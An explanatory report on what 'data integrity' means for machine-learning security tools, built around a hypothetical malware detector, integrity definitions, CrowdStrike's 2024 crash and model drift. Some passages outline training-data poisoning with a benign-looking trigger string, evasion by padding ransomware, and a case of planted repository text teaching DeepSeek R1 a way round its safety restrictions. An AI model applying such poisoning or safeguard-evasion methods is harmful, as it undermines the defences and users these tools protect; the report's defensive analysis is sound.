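# Data integrity in AI-driven security tools: what can be guaranteed and what cannot

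## How a machine-learning security tool uses data

A machine-learning security tool uses a statistical model to judge whether a file, email, network connection or log entry is hostile. Older tools apply rules that specialists write by hand, whereas a machine-learning tool derives its rule from past examples, so its behaviour depends on the data its makers collected. Companies that sell these tools often say that they "ensure data integrity", but the meaning of that claim depends on which data they are referring to.

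### The main kinds of tool

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), divides the life of a predictive model into two stages: training, when an algorithm fits the model to examples, and deployment, when the model makes predictions about new examples. When each training example comes with the right answer, the method is called supervised learning. If the answer is one of a few fixed categories, such as "malicious" and "benign", the task is called classification.

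Malware detectors are the standard example of a machine-learning security tool. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes detectors that run a program in a sealed virtual machine and monitor what it does (dynamic analysis) from detectors that inspect the file without running it (static analysis). Many commercial products use static analysis because it is fast enough to check a program before it starts.

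Spam filters apply the same idea to email, and network intrusion detectors apply it to traffic. Other tools learn what is normal and flag departures from it. DeepLog, a 2017 system for computer logs, predicts each entry from the ones before it and raises an alert when the actual entry is unexpected. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) reports that DeepLog found 96% of the anomalies in logs from a large file-storage system, and that 95% of its alerts were correct. The same survey notes that DeepLog struggles with kinds of log entry it hasn't seen before.

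Language-model assistants work on the output of other security tools. Analysts use them in a security operations centre, the team that monitors an organisation's systems. Much of the team's work is triage, which means deciding which automatic alerts to investigate and which to close. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) lists log analysis and triage among these teams' uses of language models. In the simplest arrangement, an analyst asks a chatbot questions. One field study in the alert-screening survey covers 3,090 queries to GPT-4 from 45 analysts over ten months, or about seven queries per analyst per month.

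Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an assistant that gathers the evidence itself, and tried it in a university's operations centre. The analyst supplies a ticket number. The assistant then

- fetches the ticket,
- checks any outside internet address against reputation services,
- searches the centre's logs for the internal machine that contacted that address,
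- looks up the machine's owner, and
- drafts a report.

The assistant's tools can only read data, so a failed run cannot alter the centre's records. The system keeps every message, query and raw response. Analysts reused at least part of the draft text on 98 of 108 tickets but agreed with the assistant's verdict on only 72. Those figures measure usefulness more than accuracy, since the analysts chose which tickets to bring and had seen the assistant's reasoning before they decided.

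*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test of AI assistants' accuracy. The test replayed four days of recorded activity and gave the assistants 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from an attack. The assistants had to search the logs for evidence before closing an alert or passing it to a person. Five common ways of organising the model's reasoning each missed at least 40.4% of the attack alerts. Missing data accounted for many of these misses. When the searches returned no records, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The researchers' own design runs the same underlying model in several roles, one of which challenges each proposed decision from a separate reasoning context. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. The test covered only one scenario,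 and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two kinds of website scanning, so the 3.1% miss rate may not apply to other attacks.

### The example detector, from submission to score

The rest of this report uses an invented malware detector, called "the example detector", which its vendor trains on 1,000,000 labelled files and retrains every week. Its closest public counterpart is *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of 3,238,315 files collected over 64 weeks, with a basic detector trained on them.

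The example detector's vendor gets most of its files from a shared submission service. The best-known real one is VirusTotal. According to VirusTotal's *How it works*, any user can send it a file through a web page, a browser extension or a script. More than 70 antivirus scanners and blocklist services inspect the submissions. VirusTotal shares the results with the companies behind the scanners, and it may share the files with paying customers. A stranger's upload can therefore end up in a vendor's training data. Vendors accept this because they need so many files. Severi and colleagues put the need at tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and harmless software is especially hard to cover because there is so much of it in so many versions. Vendors can also add smaller collections that their own staff have vetted.

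The vendor stores each file with its cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file's contents using a public formula. SHA-256, a common formula, produces a 256-bit hash for a file of any length. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single bit gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. Anyone who recorded the hash last month can compute it again today to see whether the file has changed, as long as the old record is genuine.

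**Antivirus engines supply the labels.** The training data consists of files, each labelled "malicious" or "benign". Joyce and colleagues labelled a file benign if no antivirus product on VirusTotal detected it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission. They labelled it malicious if five or more products without known business ties to one another detected it, and they discarded files that fell in between. Such a label records agreement among products on a certain date, and it may be wrong about the file.

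Joyce and colleagues found 6,315 files that no product detected at first but that later met the rule for malware. A vendor that retrains weekly can either use this week's files, whose labels may still be wrong, or wait a month and train on older files.

**A program extracts features.** A feature is a measurable property of a file, expressed as a number. EMBER2024 uses 2,568 features per file, including the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, details of the header and signing certificate, and the presence of 76 informative strings or string patterns. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) notes that the original EMBER format also counted the functions that a file imports and exports. The training algorithm uses these numbers and never opens the file, so an error in the stored features reaches the model even when the original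 file is intact.

**An algorithm trains the model.** Training sets the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine how features combine into a score. The EMBER2024 detector consists of decision trees, each a branching series of questions such as "is the file larger than this?". Its weights are the cut-off values in the questions and the numbers at the ends of the branches. The algorithm adds 500 trees one after another, and each new tree reduces the errors that the earlier ones left. To score a file *x*, the model adds up the number that each tree gives:

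F(x) = f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + f₅₀₀(x)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−F(x))), then converts the sum to a value between 0 and 1. The tool raises an alert when that value passes a threshold the vendor chooses.

A false alarm is an alert on a harmless file, and a missed detection is a malicious file that gets no alert. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections but increases false alarms. Joyce and colleagues trained a detector on the first 52 weeks of files and tested it on the last 12 to resemble real use, where the files are newer than the training data. With false alarms held to 1% of harmless files, the detector caught 94.48% of the malware. The test set had 303,000 files of each kind, so the detector raised about 3,000 false alarms and missed about 16,700 malicious files.

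Half of that test set was malware, but nearly all the files on an ordinary office computer are harmless. At the same setting, a company that scans a million harmless files would get 10,000 false alarms. Joyce and colleagues note that many uses need a false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but a detector with a threshold that strict will miss more malware.

**The vendor signs the weights and ships them.** A hash can show that a file has changed, but a digital signature is needed to show who made it. The vendor holds a private key, which is a secret number, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software combines the hash of the weights file with the private key to produce the signature. The customer's computer uses the public key to check that the signature fits this exact file and could only have come from the holder of the private key. This check does not test whether the model is good. NIST's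 glossary entry for *digital signature* adds that the signer cannot later deny having signed.

**The detector scores new files.** On the customer's computer, the detector extracts the same features from each new file, computes the score and logs the result. Large security companies also collect malware from their customers' machines, so a file the detector scores may be in the training data within weeks.

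Data enter the example detector, or rest in it, at these points:

| Point | Data | Who can normally add or change them |
|---|---|---|
| Submission service | New files | Anyone |
| Labelling | Antivirus verdicts and the resulting labels | Antivirus companies; the vendor, which sets the labelling rule |
| Training store | Files, hashes, labels, features | The vendor's staff and programs |
| Training run | Training program, settings, new weights | The vendor's engineers |
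| Release server | Weights, detector program, signatures | The vendor's release staff |
| Customer's computer | Files to score, installed weights, log of results | The customer, and in the case of files, whoever sends them |
| Return channel, if there is one | Files and detections from customers | Customers' machines |

### What can go wrong with the data

Five terms describe most of the problems. Tampering is the unauthorised alteration of an existing dataset, model file, program or log, as when an intruder edits the vendor's table of labels. Data poisoning is supplying or altering training data so that the resulting model behaves as an attacker wants. The attacker may need only to upload a file to the submission service. A backdoor is behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Evasion is altering an input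 at run time so that an unchanged model misclassifies it. Drift is a change over time in the data a model receives, which makes its training data less representative. It can occur without an attacker, as when a new type of malware appears that an antivirus product's model does not recognise.

The drift example comes from *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies. Tampering and poisoning overlap, because an intruder who edits stored labels to mislead the next model is doing both.

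### Two readings of the claim

"This AI tool ensures data integrity" can mean that the tool protects a customer's data. The example detector does this when it blocks ransomware, a program that encrypts the victim's files and demands payment, before it runs. This protection is not guaranteed, since a detector that performs like the EMBER2024 one misses about one malicious file in eighteen. The detector also cannot tell whether a particular document has changed since yesterday, which can be checked by comparing hashes, without machine learning.

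The sentence can also mean that someone protects the tool's own data (the training files, labels, features, weights and logs in the table above). The NSA guidance is about data in this sense. It recommends that organisations use hashes and digital signatures to make sure that nobody has tampered with the data at any stage of the system's life.

A vendor may protect its tool's own data while the tool fails to protect the customer's, or the reverse. For example, a vendor may hash every training file and sign every release, yet ship a detector that misses this month's ransomware. Another vendor's detector may catch that ransomware even though any employee can edit the labels for next week's training. The two kinds of protection are harder to separate in a language-model assistant because the logs and tickets it works from are both the customer's data and the tool's input.

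## What "data integrity" means in computer security

Even after a vendor has said whose data its claim covers, the word "integrity" still needs explaining. Computer security textbooks list it as one of three goals, alongside confidentiality (keeping information secret) and availability (keeping systems running when people need them). Specialists have accepted that list for decades, but they have not agreed on what integrity means.

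FIPS 39, a US government glossary from the 1970s, said that computer data had integrity if they matched the source documents and nobody had altered or destroyed them, by accident or on purpose. This definition suited data that clerks typed in from paper forms, but it suited later systems less well because they combine and process data until no single source document remains for comparison. In January 1989, 66 specialists at a NIST workshop tried and failed to agree on a replacement. In *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Data Integrity*, Ruthberg and Polk (1989) warned against settling on a definition too soon and asked authors to state which one they were using.

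Sandhu (1993), in *On Five Definitions of Data Integrity*, put the main candidates in order, from the widest to the narrowest:

1. Expected quality: the data are at least as good as their users expect.
2. No improper modification: nobody has changed the data in a way that they should not have.
3. No unauthorised modification: nobody has changed the data without permission.
4. One-way flow: no information from a less trusted source has reached more trusted data.
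5. No undetected change: the data are the same as before, or a check would reveal the difference.

In Sandhu's view, these all address the same problem, and each covers less of it than the one before. He did not consider any of them wrong.

### Expected quality, and the failure to act

Robert Courtney, who chaired NIST's working group on integrity, and Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation wrote the expected-quality definition as a starting point for the workshop. Courtney's informal version was that a thing has integrity if it is free from "unpleasant surprise". Poor data can therefore have integrity if their users know how poor they are. Suppose 2% of the example detector's labels are wrong. The labels have integrity if the vendor knows this and has chosen a training method that tolerates it, but not if the vendor believes that only 0.1% are wrong.

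One of the workshop's discussion groups wrote the definition as a formula. Let q₁, …, qₙ be the measured quality of the data on *n* attributes, such as accuracy and timeliness, and let e₁, …, eₙ be the quality that users expected beforehand. The data have integrity when

q₁ ≥ e₁ and q₂ ≥ e₂ and … and qₙ ≥ eₙ

Data lose integrity if they fall short on any one attribute, however good they are otherwise. The group doubted that this rule suited every application, and proposed a more general function that could give some attributes more weight and account for people's confidence in each measurement.

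Either formula needs measurements, which are hard to get. When a panel discussed Sandhu's paper in 1993, the participants agreed that data quality had no widely used measures and that the definition is almost meaningless without them. NIST had planned further workshops, but they never took place. The example detector's vendor also lacks measurements. To find out how many of its labels are wrong, it has to pay analysts to reverse-engineer at least a sample of the files and determine the correct labels.

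Users also need some basis for their expectations. Sandhu observed that organisations had traditionally dealt with a few familiar sources and learned from experience how far to trust each one. He expected data from unfamiliar sources on a network to need something like the quality seals on consumer goods. A file uploaded anonymously to a submission service has no such seal.

Sandhu's most important observation about expected quality is that people can violate it by doing nothing. Computer scientists distinguish safety requirements (something bad will not happen) from liveness requirements (something good will happen). The four narrower definitions contain only safety requirements, so data that meet them today will continue to meet them until somebody acts, hardware faults aside. Expected quality also includes liveness requirements. If the example detector's vendor stops collecting files,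 the stored files don't change, but new malware keeps appearing (a form of drift) and the collection becomes more outdated every week.

Access controls and logs respond to actions on data. They can block an unauthorized edit or record who made a change, but they cannot supply malware samples that nobody has collected. To keep data current, a person or program has to collect new data on a schedule.

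### Four definitions based on changes to data

*Integrity Mechanisms in Database Management Systems* (Sandhu and Jajodia, 1990) defines integrity in terms of improper modification, which includes adding and deleting records as well as changing them. It uses "improper" rather than "unauthorised" because people who have every permission they need can still damage data. Sandhu later wrote that most integrity problems come from well-meaning, authorised staff. What counts as improper depends on an organisation's policy, so a vendor that uses this definition has to write the policy before anyone can check its integrity claim.

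European and Canadian security criteria of the early 1990s used "unauthorised" instead. In practice, an unauthorised change is usually one that the computer's access controls do not allow. Sandhu objected that the list of permissions is itself data, and an administrator can get it wrong. If the administrator mistakenly lets a trainee edit the example detector's labels, every edit the trainee makes is authorised.

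K. J. Biba of the MITRE Corporation, a US research organisation, proposed the one-way-flow rule in 1977. An administrator assigns an integrity level to every program and every item of data. Information may flow from a higher level to a lower one, but never upwards. If the example detector's training store has a high level and the public submission service has a low one, no submitted file may enter the store, whether or not it is harmful. The vendor cannot train a detector that way, so it needs a trusted program to inspect files and raise their level. The rule then protects the store only as well as that program does. Researchers have recently revived integrity levels for language-model agents that read text from strangers.

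Sandhu also pointed out that Biba's rule works badly for audit logs. Every program must be able to write to the log, so the log has a low integrity level, yet investigators need it to be among the most trustworthy files on the system. He also showed that the rule is mathematically the same as the Bell-LaPadula model, the standard military rule for protecting secrets, with the levels reversed. He concluded that one-way flow covers only a very small part of data integrity.

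The narrowest definition of integrity, which comes from computer networks, was also the easiest to meet. It requires that data arrive unchanged, or at least that the recipient can detect a change. Hashes and digital signatures detect changes well, and engineers could already meet this definition in 1989. Of the workshop's five discussion groups, only the telecommunications group concluded that existing technology was good enough for its purposes. The groups on operating systems and applications called for new technology, and the group on formal models found no fully satisfactory model.

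### Controlled procedures and checks against the world

*A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (Clark and Wilson, 1987) started the debate that led to the workshop. Most work on computer security at the time concerned secrecy, which was the US Defense Department's priority. Businesses worry more about whether their accounts are right. Clark and Wilson argued that the levels used to protect military secrets could not express what a business needs, and proposed a model based on commercial practice.

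Ruthberg and Polk describe its three technical parts:

- Constrained data items are the data that the rules protect.
- Transformation procedures are the only programs that may change those data. Someone certifies each program before anyone uses it.
- Integrity verification procedures check that the data are in a valid state, as when an accountant reconciles the books.

If a verification procedure finds the data valid today, and every transformation procedure turns valid data into valid data, then the data will stay valid after any number of changes. This reasoning is sound, but it relies on correct certification. Sandhu and Jajodia note that no general method can decide whether a program is correct. Certifiers use testing, formal verification and quality assurance, which give only limited confidence.

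In the example detector, the table of labels would be a constrained data item. The vendor might certify one label-correction program, which prompts the user for a reason and keeps the old value. Each permission in this model links a user, a procedure and the data the user may run it on. An analyst, Ana, could run the correction program on the label table but could not open the table in a spreadsheet and type over it.

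Ana could still use the certified program to enter a wrong label. Sandhu and Jajodia quote Clark and Wilson's requirement that no user, "even if authorized", may corrupt a company's records. Clark and Wilson's main answer is separation of duties, which means dividing a task so that no one person can complete it alone. *Commercial Security*, a page on the Cambridge University computer laboratory's website, gives the example of a warehouse where the person who enters new stock may not also check stock out, because someone with both jobs could adjust both entries to hide a theft. The example detector's vendor could have one analyst propose a change of label and another approve it. This would stop many careless or dishonest edits, but it would fail if the two analysts agreed to cheat or the second approved everything without looking.

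Sandhu and Jajodia add that an organisation needs a log from which it can reconstruct events. Staff need somewhat more access than their tasks strictly require, because work would otherwise become very slow. Some misuse therefore remains possible, but the prospect of being discovered through the log discourages it.

Clark and Wilson also insisted on checks against the outside world. If an inventory record shows the wrong number of items in stock, copying that number correctly into the balance sheet doesn't help, and someone has to count the items in the warehouse. The equivalent for the example detector is to have analysts examine a random sample of labelled files without seeing the labels.

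Such a check finds common errors more reliably than rare ones. Suppose the vendor checks 1,000 of its 1,000,000 labels. If 2% of all labels are wrong, the sample will contain about 20 errors, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate. If only 100 labels in the whole collection are wrong, the sample has about a 10% chance of containing any of them.

Sandhu placed the Clark-Wilson model under "no improper modification", with a small liveness requirement. That requirement comes from the model's verification procedures, because a company that checks its records against the real world will presumably correct the errors it finds, including records that have become outdated.

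### The definition in US law

US federal law (Title 44 of the US Code) defines integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The definition also covers authenticity and nonrepudiation. Information is authentic if it comes from its stated source, and nonrepudiation means that people cannot later deny what they sent or signed.

FIPS 199 is a 2004 NIST standard for rating federal agencies' systems by the harm a security failure would cause. It repeats the statute's wording, then defines a loss of integrity as "the unauthorized modification or destruction of information". The two phrases differ in the way Sandhu and Jajodia had warned about. If an employee with permission to edit a database ruins it by mistake, the change is improper but not unauthorised, so, read literally, the statute's definition of integrity covers the accident but the standard's definition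 of a loss does not. Neither wording clearly covers data that were wrong when they arrived or have since gone out of date.

### Five test cases

The example detector shows where the definitions disagree. Consider five events:

- A hardware fault flips one bit in the installed weights on a customer's computer.
- An analyst at the vendor, who has permission to correct labels, marks a large batch of ransomware as benign.
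- Several honest antivirus companies misjudge a harmless file, and the vendor stores it with the label "malicious".
- An attacker submits a harmless program, which receives the correct label "benign". The program contains an unusual string that the attacker will later put into malware, in the hope that the next model will treat the string as a sign of safety.
- The vendor stops collecting files, and two years later it is still using the old ones.

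The table shows whether each event violates integrity under each definition. The statute falls under "no improper modification", and FIPS 199's definition of a loss of integrity falls under "no unauthorised modification".

| Definition | Flipped bit | Permitted but wrong edit | Honest false label | Truthful file meant to mislead | Data two years old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected quality | Yes, if users expect an exact copy | Yes | Only if errors exceed the expected rate | Only if users expect data that are safe to train on | Yes |
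| No improper modification | Yes | Yes | Depends on the policy | Depends on the policy | No |
| No unauthorised modification | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| One-way flow | No | No | Yes, if the companies rank below the training store | Yes, if the submission service ranks below the training store | No |
| No undetected change | Only if no check would reveal it | Only if the edit leaves no trace | No | No | No |
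| Clark-Wilson model | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the rules require regular outside checks |

The flipped bit is the simplest case, and a hash check of the installed weights would find it. Biba's rule does not apply, because no information has moved from a lower integrity level to a higher one. Access controls do not help either, because the change, though unauthorised, involved no access request that they could refuse.

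An edit can satisfy the definitions of integrity that require permission without satisfying those that require correct results. A hash check can show that the label table differs from last week's copy, but the table is supposed to change every week, so someone who knows about malware has to look at what changed.

The false label was already wrong when the vendor stored it, so even an exact copy is wrong. Under Courtney and Ware's definition, a single false label does not violate integrity if the vendor expects a certain number of them. Under the Clark-Wilson model it does, because the record does not match the file, but the vendor will find out only if an analyst happens to check that file.

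The truthful file is the hardest case. The program is harmless, its label is correct, the attacker was entitled to submit it, and nobody has altered it since. Biba's rule would keep it out, but only by keeping out honest submissions from the same service as well. A ban on unauthorised modification would not, because the example detector's vendor lets anyone contribute. This is consistent with Sandhu's ordering, in which one-way flow is narrower than "no unauthorised modification", because Sandhu treated Biba's rule as one way of deciding what is unauthorised. If the vendor adopted Biba's levels, the same submission would become unauthorised.

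### The present disagreement

Schneier and Ottenheimer (2025), in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity*, argue for a broad definition that requires a guarantee against unauthorised modification, the ability to verify every transformation, and information that is accurate and consistent over time. They divide integrity into four areas: the quality and authenticity of what enters a system, correct processing, correct storage and transmission, and use that respects the context in which the data was collected. Schneier writes in *The Age of Integrity* that a system that fails to guarantee the accuracy of its data has suffered an integrity breach, even if nobody manipulated anything.

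Several of Schneier and Ottenheimer's examples involve no attacker. In one, the security company CrowdStrike sent customers a faulty update in 2024 that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. A check for tampering would have found nothing wrong, because CrowdStrike itself released the update. Another example is the North American blackout of 2003, in which a control-room process failed to refresh properly. That failure resembles the example detector's two-year-old data because in both cases the harm came from something that should have happened and did not.

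On this view, all five test cases count as integrity failures, including the truthful file, because Schneier treats any attack that manipulates training data as an integrity violation. The wide meaning has the advantage of covering what customers care about. A customer whose detector misses ransomware gains little from hearing that the bad training labels were authentic. The usage is also familiar outside security. Sandhu and Jajodia quote the database writer C. J. Date, who used "security" to mean protection against unauthorised alteration and "integrity" to mean accuracy or validity.

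When "data integrity" covers both unaltered files and correct labels, no single test can establish it. A vendor can prove that a file matches its hash, but it can only estimate how many labels are correct. If the vendor calls both "integrity", buyers may take the proof as support for the estimate.

The wide meaning also overlaps with confidentiality and availability, the other two goals of security. Schneier and Ottenheimer count as an integrity failure a 2023 fault that showed ChatGPT users other people's conversations, which most specialists would call a breach of confidentiality. The CrowdStrike crash was also a loss of availability. The operating-systems group at the 1989 workshop had likewise objected that Courtney and Ware's definition could apply equally well to secrecy and availability.

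*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) uses a narrower meaning. It deals with the most advanced general-purpose AI models and defines integrity as freedom from secret or unauthorised modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour. The definition covers the weights, the training data and the computers that train and run the model. Investigators can apply it by establishing whether someone interfered with the system, and whether the people responsible for it knew and agreed. The definition does not cover honest labelling mistakes or old data, so a model can have integrity in this sense and still perform poorly.

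The word "secret" extends the definition to attacks that need no unauthorised access, as one of their own examples shows. They report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories, and that the Chinese language model DeepSeek R1 learned from it a way for users to get around its safety restrictions. Anyone may publish text in a public repository, and nobody had to break into the developer's systems. The example fits the definition because the effect on the model was secret, whether or not each step was authorised. By the same reasoning, the truthful file in the table would count as an attack on the example detector's integrity, because someone has secretly used authentic data to change how the model behaves. The definition is therefore wider than "no unauthorised modification", and a vendor cannot satisfy it with access controls and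 hashes alone.

Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on learned models, use "integrity" in a third sense. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as deliberate interference that makes a model perform badly and give predictions that suit the attacker, so integrity in this sense depends on the model's output. If a criminal adds harmless-looking text to a piece of ransomware until the example detector scores it below the alert threshold, the evasion counts as an integrity violation in their taxonomy, even though every hash and signature is still correct.

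The same taxonomy covers only deliberate attacks, so it leaves out the flipped bit, the honest labeling mistake and the old data, problems that other specialists would put first. It also lists some data poisoning under availability, because an attacker may want to make a model useless to everyone rather than get particular wrong answers from it. An intruder who scrambled half of the example detector's labels for that purpose would have tampered with stored data, the oldest kind of integrity failure, but the taxonomy would count the attack as an availability breakdown. Banerjee and Aarne classify the same kind of damage as "model sabotage" and treat it as an attack on integrity.

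This third usage draws attention to attacks that file checks cannot detect, but it can cause misunderstanding. If a vendor checks all its files and reports no integrity violations, a researcher may take that to mean that nobody fooled the detector.

From here on, "integrity in the narrow sense" means that nobody has changed the data without authorisation, or that a check would reveal any such change. "Integrity in the broad sense" means that the data are accurate, complete and current enough for their intended use. Wrong outputs caused by an attacker are called "evasion", "poisoning" or "backdoor", depending on the method.

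## Why intact data do not make a reliable model

Intact data are not enough to show that a security tool works, though a buyer may conclude that they are. Comparing files with their recorded hashes can establish only that the files have not changed since the hashes were recorded, which is one of several facts the buyer's conclusion depends on.

### Reliability, accuracy and robustness

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy AI system, including "valid and reliable" and "secure and resilient". Integrity comes under security, since a system may count as secure if its protections against unauthorised access preserve its confidentiality, integrity and availability. Whether the system gives correct answers is a question of validity and reliability, which NIST treats as the base for the other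 characteristics. The chapter includes secure but inaccurate systems among those to avoid. NIST is revising the framework, so the wording may change.

The chapter takes its definitions from international standards:

- Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that a system meets the requirements of a particular use.
- Reliability is the ability to work as required without failing, for a stated period and under stated conditions.
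- Accuracy is the closeness of results to the true values, or to values that people accept as true.
- Robustness is the ability to keep performing equally well in varied circumstances.

Suppose the example detector catches 94.48% of malware with false alarms held to 1%, as the EMBER2024 detector did. This figure measures accuracy against "values that people accept as true", which here are labels from antivirus products. If all the products misjudge a file and the detector repeats their mistake, its answer still counts as correct.

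The figure becomes a claim about reliability once the vendor says how long it holds and for which files, such as "for 12 weeks after training, on files like those that people submit to VirusTotal". The detector is robust if it also does well outside those conditions, for example on in-house business software that nobody has submitted. From here on, "model reliability" means how consistently a model gives correct outputs under the conditions in which people use it.

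### From intact data to a reliable tool

Written out in full, the argument from intact data to a reliable tool has four premises:

1. Nobody has changed the data since the vendor collected them.
2. The data were true when the vendor collected them.
3. The data represent what the tool will meet in use.
4. Training produced a rule that also works on files outside the training data.

Integrity in the narrow sense supports only the first premise. The others need different evidence, and any of them can be false even when every hash matches.

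A hash preserves a false label as faithfully as a correct one, so it is no evidence that the data were true.

How well the data represent what the tool will be used on depends on the customer as well as the vendor. People choose which files to send to a submission service, so its collection may differ considerably from the files on a hospital's or a bank's computers. A collection that represented those files well last year may no longer do so.

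A detector needs a rule that generalises, as an extreme case shows. Suppose the vendor replaces the example detector with a program that stores the hashes and labels of the 1,000,000 training files. It looks up each new file by its hash and labels it "benign" if it finds no match. This program makes no mistakes on the training files. But even if the data are unchanged, true and representative, it misses every new piece of malware, including one that differs from a training file by a single bit. Learning algorithms can make a milder version of this error, called overfitting, when they fit accidental details of the training files. Vendors check for it by testing the model on files kept out of training.

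Unauthorised changes do not always make a model unreliable. When a hardware fault flips one bit in the example detector's installed weights, the effect depends on which bit flips. Suppose the detector adds a weight of 0.1 to the score of every file that reaches the end of a particular branch in one tree. In the standard 64-bit format, flipping the last bit changes the weight by about 10⁻¹⁷, which would affect almost no verdicts. Flipping the highest bit of the exponent turns the weight into about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁷, so the detector raises an alert on every file that reaches the end of that branch.

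Joyce and colleagues allowed each tree 64 such end points. If a company scanned a million harmless files and they were spread evenly among the end points, it would get about 15,600 alerts from that one end point. A hash check would give the same result for the two faults.

These examples fill all four combinations:

| | Reliable tool | Unreliable tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intact data | The example detector in the weeks after training | The same detector several years later, without retraining |
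| Altered data | The example detector with the last bit of one weight flipped | The example detector with an exponent bit of that weight flipped |

File checks contribute to reliability indirectly. The vendor measures error rates on a specific weights file, and a matching hash shows that the customer is running the same file, so the measurements apply to the customer's copy. A matching hash does not improve measurements that were poor or are now out of date.

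### CrowdStrike's July 2024 update

The four premises concern the model and its data, but a security tool also contains ordinary software, which can fail independently. In 2024, for example, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. The company's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains what went wrong.

CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor is a program that runs on customers' computers and watches for attacks. Its machine-learning models arrive with each new version. Between versions, CrowdStrike sends out files containing patterns of suspicious behaviour, which its engineers write by hand.

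In February 2024 CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that abuse the channels Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of the new type listed 21 input values, but the sensor's code supplied only 20. The mismatch had no effect at first, because every pattern CrowdStrike released accepted any value in the 21st position, so the sensor did not need to read it.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike released a pattern that required a particular match in the 21st position. The sensor looked for a 21st value, read past the end of the list into unrelated memory, and crashed. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so Windows crashed too. Ten days later, about 99% of the Windows sensors were online again.

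CrowdStrike had tested the new type of pattern, but all 12 automated test cases accepted any value in the 21st position. A separate program checked and passed the July file before release, on the assumption that the sensor would supply 21 values.

The faulty file was authentic. CrowdStrike's *Tech Analysis* (2024) explains that the sensor downloads each of these files over a connection that verifies the company's server, compares the file with its SHA-256 hash, and repeats the comparison before loading it from disk. If those checks already worked this way in July, the faulty file must have passed them, because the sensors loaded it.

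The fault was not in a learned model. CrowdStrike describes the content of these files as "separate and distinct" from the sensor's AI detection, so the crash is not evidence of how good or bad its models are. It does show that a customer needs more than a good model and authentic files.

CrowdStrike's repairs all concern what a file does when the sensor runs it. A build program now checks the number of inputs, and the sensor no longer reads past the end of the list. New tests require specific matches in every field. Updates go to a small group of computers first, and customers have more control over when they receive them.

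### How malware detectors age

Drift, the change over time in the data a model receives, makes its training data less representative. The NSA's guidance lists drift as a data security risk.

For years, many researchers tested malware detectors in a way that concealed drift. They shuffled files from several years, trained the detector on most of them and tested it on the rest, so it could learn from files newer than those it was tested on. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much this inflated the results, using two well-known detectors and 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious.

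Their measure was the F1 score, which combines precision (P, the share of alerts that are correct) and recall (R, the share of malware that the detector finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Two detectors scored 0.91 and 0.83 out of a possible 1 on shuffled data. After training on apps from 2014, they scored 0.58 and 0.32 on apps from 2015 and 2016.

The proportion of malware in the test also affected the scores. With 90% malware in both the training and the test data, the same detectors scored 0.94 and 0.96, even with the dates in the right order, but a program that called every app malicious would have scored 0.95 on the same test.

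Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, followed the decline for much longer, using about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and never updated them. The results below are for a detector built with LightGBM, the program that Joyce and colleagues used for EMBER2024. The first row covers two months of apps that the researchers kept out of training.

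| Apps tested | F1 score | Malware missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

By the last period, the detector missed nearly two-thirds of the malware but raised fewer false alarms than when it was new. A customer who judged it by the number of false alarms would have thought it was improving.

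Scores fell sharply between 2016 and 2017, recovered somewhat in 2019–2022, and fell again between 2023 and 2024. On an older collection of Android apps, the score of a similar detector fell from 86% to 67% and then levelled off at about 68%. Because the decline is uneven, a vendor can't work out an expiry date for its model from the average rate of decay.

Haque and colleagues suggested that false alarms stayed low because harmless apps change less than malware. Several of the same researchers later reported evidence against this in *McNdroid* (Kamol, Lopez and colleagues, 2026). They compared each year's apps with those of 2013 and found that the harmless ones had changed more than the malware, especially in how their internal functions call one another. The low false-alarm rate still lacks a good explanation.

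No serious vendor would leave a detector unchanged for a decade, so these figures describe the worst case. Kamol and colleagues also tested updating the detector each month with 400 apps selected for labelling. With the better of two updating methods, and features taken from the app's files without running it, the F1 score was 95.9% on apps from 2014, 87.0% on apps from 2016–2017 and 70.5% on apps from 2018–2025. Without updates, the best detector using the same kind of features scored 35.7% in the last period.

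Retraining helped a great deal but did not restore the original performance. The example detector's vendor would probably do better, since it has far more than 400 new labels a month. The updating method also matters, because the other one scored only 20.6% in the last period with the same number of labels.

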